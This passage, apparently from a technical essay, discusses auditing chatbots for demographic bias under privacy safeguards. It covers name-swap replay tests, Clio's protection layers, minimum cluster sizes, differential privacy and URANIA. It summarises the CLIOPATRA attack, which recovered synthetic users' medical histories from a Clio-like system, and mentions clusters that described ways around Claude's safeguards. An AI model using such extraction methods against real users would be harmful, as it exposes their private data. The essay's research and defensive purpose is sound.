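This requires no demographic records, because the auditor assigns the groups. It also permits a more precise comparison than two separate samples of users would, since both groups ask exactly the same questions. Suppose the auditor sends 500 prompts once with a name from group A and once with a name from group B. If $b$ prompts get a bad reply only for B and $c$ only for A, the effect of the name is $(b-c)/500$, and the test statistic is

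$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}.$$

With $b=60$ and $c=25$, the name raises the rate of bad replies by seven percentage points, and $z$ is 3.8. Prompts with the same outcome for both names do not affect $z$. The effect on real users would be smaller if the chatbot rarely knew their names. If it had a name in 15% of chats, as ChatGPT did in 2024, a seven-point effect would add only about one point to the group gap.

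The auditor can then read the two results together:

| | Replay finds an effect | Replay finds no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster with bad outcomes | The marker makes replies worse on this topic, though the topic may also be hard for everyone | Topic, difficulty or writing style probably explains the cluster gap, which can still harm a group that often asks about this |
| Ordinary cluster | The chatbot treats the groups unequally, and the cluster's average hid it | There is no sign of a problem with this marker, but another marker might have an effect |

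*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) used a similar sequence, though not to compare demographic groups. It identified the first reply in each simulated conversation that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour, then regenerated that reply twice, once after the user's original message and once after a calmer version. The calmer message made the reply less concerning, which showed that the user's wording had contributed to the problem.

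Repeating the original message guards against the winner's curse. If auditors picked the worst replies and compared them only with new replies to changed messages, they would mistake a chance improvement for an effect of the change. A demographic replay should likewise generate new replies for every marker, including the user's real name if the chatbot knew it.

Replaying many clusters can get expensive. With 20 clusters, 500 prompts in each and two markers, the auditor needs 20,000 replies, and using several names per group would multiply that number. *Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of queries needed to audit classifiers by choosing those that should narrow the range of possible group gaps the most. To estimate a gap to within 0.02, the method needed 144 queries instead of 5,956 on a hate speech detector with a planted bias, and 340 instead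 of 1,748 when GPT-4.1 mini predicted people's professions from biographies. The method requires group labels and correct answers for the items it chooses from. Replay supplies the labels, but an auditor would still need the correct answers and would have to adapt the method from classifier scores to open-ended replies.

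## How privacy safeguards limit what an audit can find

Publishing clusters can expose the people in them. Suppose a company publishes a cluster of 12 chats about asylum appeals by members of one church, and reports that the AI refused 75% of the requests. This would be useful to an auditor, but anyone who knows the congregation could guess what its members asked. The usual protections are to drop the cluster or merge it into a larger, vaguer one, but both remove the finding, and they affect small groups first.

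### Clio's four layers

Clio, Anthropic's tool for clustering Claude conversations, has four layers of protection, as Tamkin and colleagues describe:

1. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details.
2. Clio drops clusters with too few accounts or too few conversations.
3. The model that writes the cluster descriptions also has instructions to leave out private details.
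4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Private information here includes anything that identifies a small group, such as a village of 100 people. To test the layers, Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate the privacy of 5,000 conversations at each stage, from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. No cluster description scored below 4. The rating model correctly rated 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details.

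Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these protections may hide some important clusters and that Clio cannot find rare patterns. Clio also does not support analysis by geography, so an auditor could not use it to compare regions.

### What a minimum size removes

If 50 of 10,000 users belong to a group and are spread evenly over 20 clusters of 500 people, each cluster contains two or three of them. A company that requires at least 50 users per published figure could release each cluster's refusal rate, but not the rate for the group's members inside it. Anthropic applies its minimum to such overlaps between a group and a cluster as well as to whole clusters. An auditor would therefore be unable to measure the gaps within clusters, which made up more than half of the group gap in the Dutch student data.

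Even if all 50 members were in a cluster of their own, they would only just meet the minimum, and holding back half of them for testing would leave only 25 in each half. To have 50 members in each of the 20 clusters, the group would need 1,000 members, which would take a sample of 200,000 users.

Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, which can hide a disparity without removing anyone from the data. If Claude refused 50% of the 40 chats in one cluster and 10% of the 160 chats in the clusters merged with it, the published refusal rate would be 18%.

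Readers can sometimes work out a withheld small number from the published figures. In an example from Anthropic, a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining one must show high frustration. Anthropic counts such an inference as a privacy harm only if it exposes someone. To prevent it, a publisher would have to withhold a second figure, which would leave the auditor with less information.

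*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured how a minimum cluster size affects privacy leaks and the number of clusters published. Mehta planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations, clustered them, and published summaries that quoted typical examples. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings, 50 leaked at least one. A minimum of 25 conversations per cluster, combined with software that deletes strings resembling personal details, reduced the leaks to zero but also cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32.

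The zero is weak evidence that the defences work, because the software's search patterns covered the planted strings. Mehta also did not test the two defences separately, and not quoting users would have avoided most of the problem. The clusters lost to the minimum are more informative. These 22 clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they probably averaged about ten conversations each. The minimum thus removed 41% of the clusters but only a small share of the conversations. Average coherence, a measure of how similar the conversations in a cluster are, barely changed, because it is calculated only from the clusters that remain.

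### Cliopatra and Anthropic's privacy audit

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an outsider could extract private information from a system like Clio. The attack was run on a local copy, not Anthropic's live system, and targeted synthetic medical chats. An attacker who knew someone's age, gender and one symptom could recover their medical history in up to 65% of cases, and when the attack produced an answer, it was almost always right.

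The 65% figure is for the most vulnerable of four model families, and the figure for Claude models was 17%. The attack also succeeded less often as the dataset grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the attack on Claude models succeeded for 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 chats but only 2% in one of 100,000. The automated review flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions that revealed a disease. It often treated age, gender and symptoms as harmless general details, although together they can identify a person.

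Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic before publishing. They write that the company commented on how feasible the attack was, acknowledged the overall risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

In August 2026 Anthropic published data from its pilot with outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The researchers never saw raw conversations. Anthropic's staff read every cluster description before the researchers did, and altered or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of the clusters in each study, in some cases because a cluster described ways around Claude's safeguards.

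Anthropic also gave the data to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks to identify users. They identified nobody, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool because its description contained distinctive phrases. Anthropic did not consider this a privacy violation, since it revealed nothing about an identifiable person or organisation.

The two sides still disagree about the risk that outsiders could plant conversations to expose someone. Anthropic says this is possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because the outsider would not know a study's question or dates, and the planted chats would have to get through random sampling and review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers and their acquaintances might know a study's design in advance, and that the audit does not rule out the attack.

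The audit leaves the question open because Imperial's team examined finished clusters. However, each study in the pilot used about 250,000 conversations, more than any dataset in the Cliopatra tests, and larger datasets made the attack much less successful. The risk to a typical user is probably small.

Anthropic intends to make clusters less revealing by substantially raising the minimum number of users per cluster, which could make audits harder. If the minimum rose from 50 to 500, for example, a group that makes up 0.5% of users would need a sample of 100,000 users before it could have a publishable cluster, even if all its members landed in the same one.

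### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what an organisation publishes, so it does not depend on a model recognising private details. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, $M$ the procedure that produces the published result, and $S$ any set of possible results. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if

$$P(M(D)\in S)\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S).$$

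A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives more privacy. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.65, so adding someone's record can make any result at most 65% more likely.

The simplest way to achieve this for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero. One record changes a count by at most one, so the noise needs a standard deviation of $\sqrt2/\varepsilon$, or about 2.8 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If a chatbot refused 10 of 50 people in a cluster, the published count might easily be 7 or 13, which would suggest a refusal rate of 14% or 26% instead of 20%.

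The table compares this noise with ordinary sampling error for a true refusal rate of 20%. It treats the cluster's size as known, although a company may have to add noise to the size too.

| People in the cluster | Privacy noise | Sampling error | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 5.7 points | 8.0 points |
| 500 | 0.57 points | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.06 points | 0.57 points | 0.57 points |

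In a cluster of 50, the noise costs as much precision as losing half the members. In a cluster of 5,000, it is negligible.

An audit usually publishes more than one metric, and their values of $\varepsilon$ add up. An auditor who wants five bias metrics for a total of 0.5 has only 0.1 for each, which raises the noise to 28 points in a cluster of 50. Publishing one metric for many clusters uses no extra $\varepsilon$ if each person is in only one cluster. But if a user can contribute ten conversations, protecting the user instead of each conversation requires ten times the noise, unless the auditor uses only one conversation per person.

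*Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (Vologdin, Tao and Gilad, 2026) shows how the noise added to protect privacy affects comparisons in real data. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the median reoffending risk score for one small category of criminal charge was −6.3, when the real values were close to 2. In a larger set of American census data, the difference between the sexes remained clear, with the noisy results putting 30.4% of men and 11.0% of women above an income of $50,000.

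Vologdin and colleagues propose calculating a single score for how strongly an outcome depends on a protected attribute, which analysts can use to detect a possible disparity when noise distorts the group averages. But a single score can understate disparities that affect small groups. In the census data, the largest gap between racial groups was 14 points, about three-quarters of the gap between the sexes, but one of their scores was 0.002 for race and 0.015 for sex. This is probably partly because the racial groups furthest apart are small. Calculating the scores also requires a record of the protected attribute.

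### URANIA and the topics it loses

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that works much like Clio but has a formal privacy guarantee. The system finds cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, adds noise to each cluster's size, and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model describes the cluster using only the most common keywords. The second model never receives the conversations, so it cannot repeat their private details.

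Liu and colleagues compared URANIA with a simplified Clio on public chats. At the loosest privacy setting, URANIA produced about 3,700 clusters and covered 72% of the topics that the simplified Clio found. At the strictest, it produced about 300 clusters and covered 8%. Even the strictest setting, with a total $\varepsilon$ of about 5 across its steps, was much looser than the 0.5 in the example above.

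Between the loosest privacy setting and the next one, the number of clusters fell by 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that private clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, but they could not tell which. If these are mostly rare topics, an audit would miss the groups that ask about them. Judging the published summaries would not reveal the missing topics, because a language model preferred URANIA's summaries to the non-private ones in 62% to 70% of comparisons.

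A formal guarantee also protects people only if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. When Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on URANIA, between 15% and 51% of the attack's answers were right at an $\varepsilon$ of 25, depending on the model, and between 58% and 100% were right at an $\varepsilon$ of 50.

Very large datasets make strict privacy limits more practical. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) applied URANIA to 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating or editing images and published about 800 clusters with a total $\varepsilon$ of at most 0.04. Random sampling helps keep $\varepsilon$ this low because nobody can be sure that the sample contains a particular conversation. For example, if a sample includes 1% of all conversations, an $\varepsilon$ of 1.6 within the sample amounts to about 0.04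 overall.

Tucker-Ray and colleagues compared how often people made certain requests, such as removing an object from a picture. An auditor could measure refusals in the same way. But even with millions of conversations, the data were too noisy to compare the complexity of people's language precisely, and the researchers still dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations.

### Keeping small groups visible

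A larger sample helps with both minimum sizes and noise. Clio could process one conversation from each of the 200,000 users in the earlier example for only about $100, but the company needs that many users and has to process more people's private chats. The auditor also has to keep the number of clusters fixed, because Clio normally adjusts it to the size of the dataset. If ten times as many conversations produce ten times as many clusters, each cluster is no larger than before.

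Another option is to run the audit in a secure environment without a minimum cluster size and publish only the conclusions. Anthropic already does something similar when it looks for abuse. Tamkin and colleagues explain that these safety investigations omit the minimum cluster size and the automated review, and that a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In a fairness audit run this way, more people could see sensitive information, and the public would have to trust results it cannot check. EU law also restricts who may handle data on ethnicity or religion. Outside auditors could work under supervision, but Anthropic found its pilot slow and resource-intensive even though nobody outside the company saw a conversation.

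An auditor can use a separate query to measure a small group without dividing it among clusters. If the group's 50 members write in a minority language, the auditor can ask how many of them the chatbot refused, on any topic. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the noise in the refusal rate is 5.7 percentage points. Asking the same question in each of 20 clusters, where the group has two or three members, would raise the noise above 100 points.

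*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a system that counts concepts the analyst has defined in advance. It counts them across a whole collection, including conversations that clustering would have separated. Predefined concepts also make repeated audits easier to compare, because clusters from different datasets may not match. To protect people who contribute many conversations, the system limits each user's total influence on the counts, which means losing some of those people's data.

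Separate queries require someone to suspect a problem with the group first, and each query uses up some of the privacy limit. If an auditor asks about four small groups that may overlap, with a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, the noise for a group of 50 rises to about 23 points. Without noise, someone could work out a group's result by subtracting one answer from another. For example, if a company published the exact number of refusals among all users and among all users except Welsh speakers, the difference would be the number of refusals among Welsh speakers.

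A company that keeps a minimum size could at least publish one combined outcome rate for all the clusters it withholds. In Mehta's test, the 22 dropped clusters would have had about 220 conversations combined, well above the minimum of 25. A high combined rate would give an auditor reason to examine the withheld clusters in a secure environment, though it would not identify the badly treated group.
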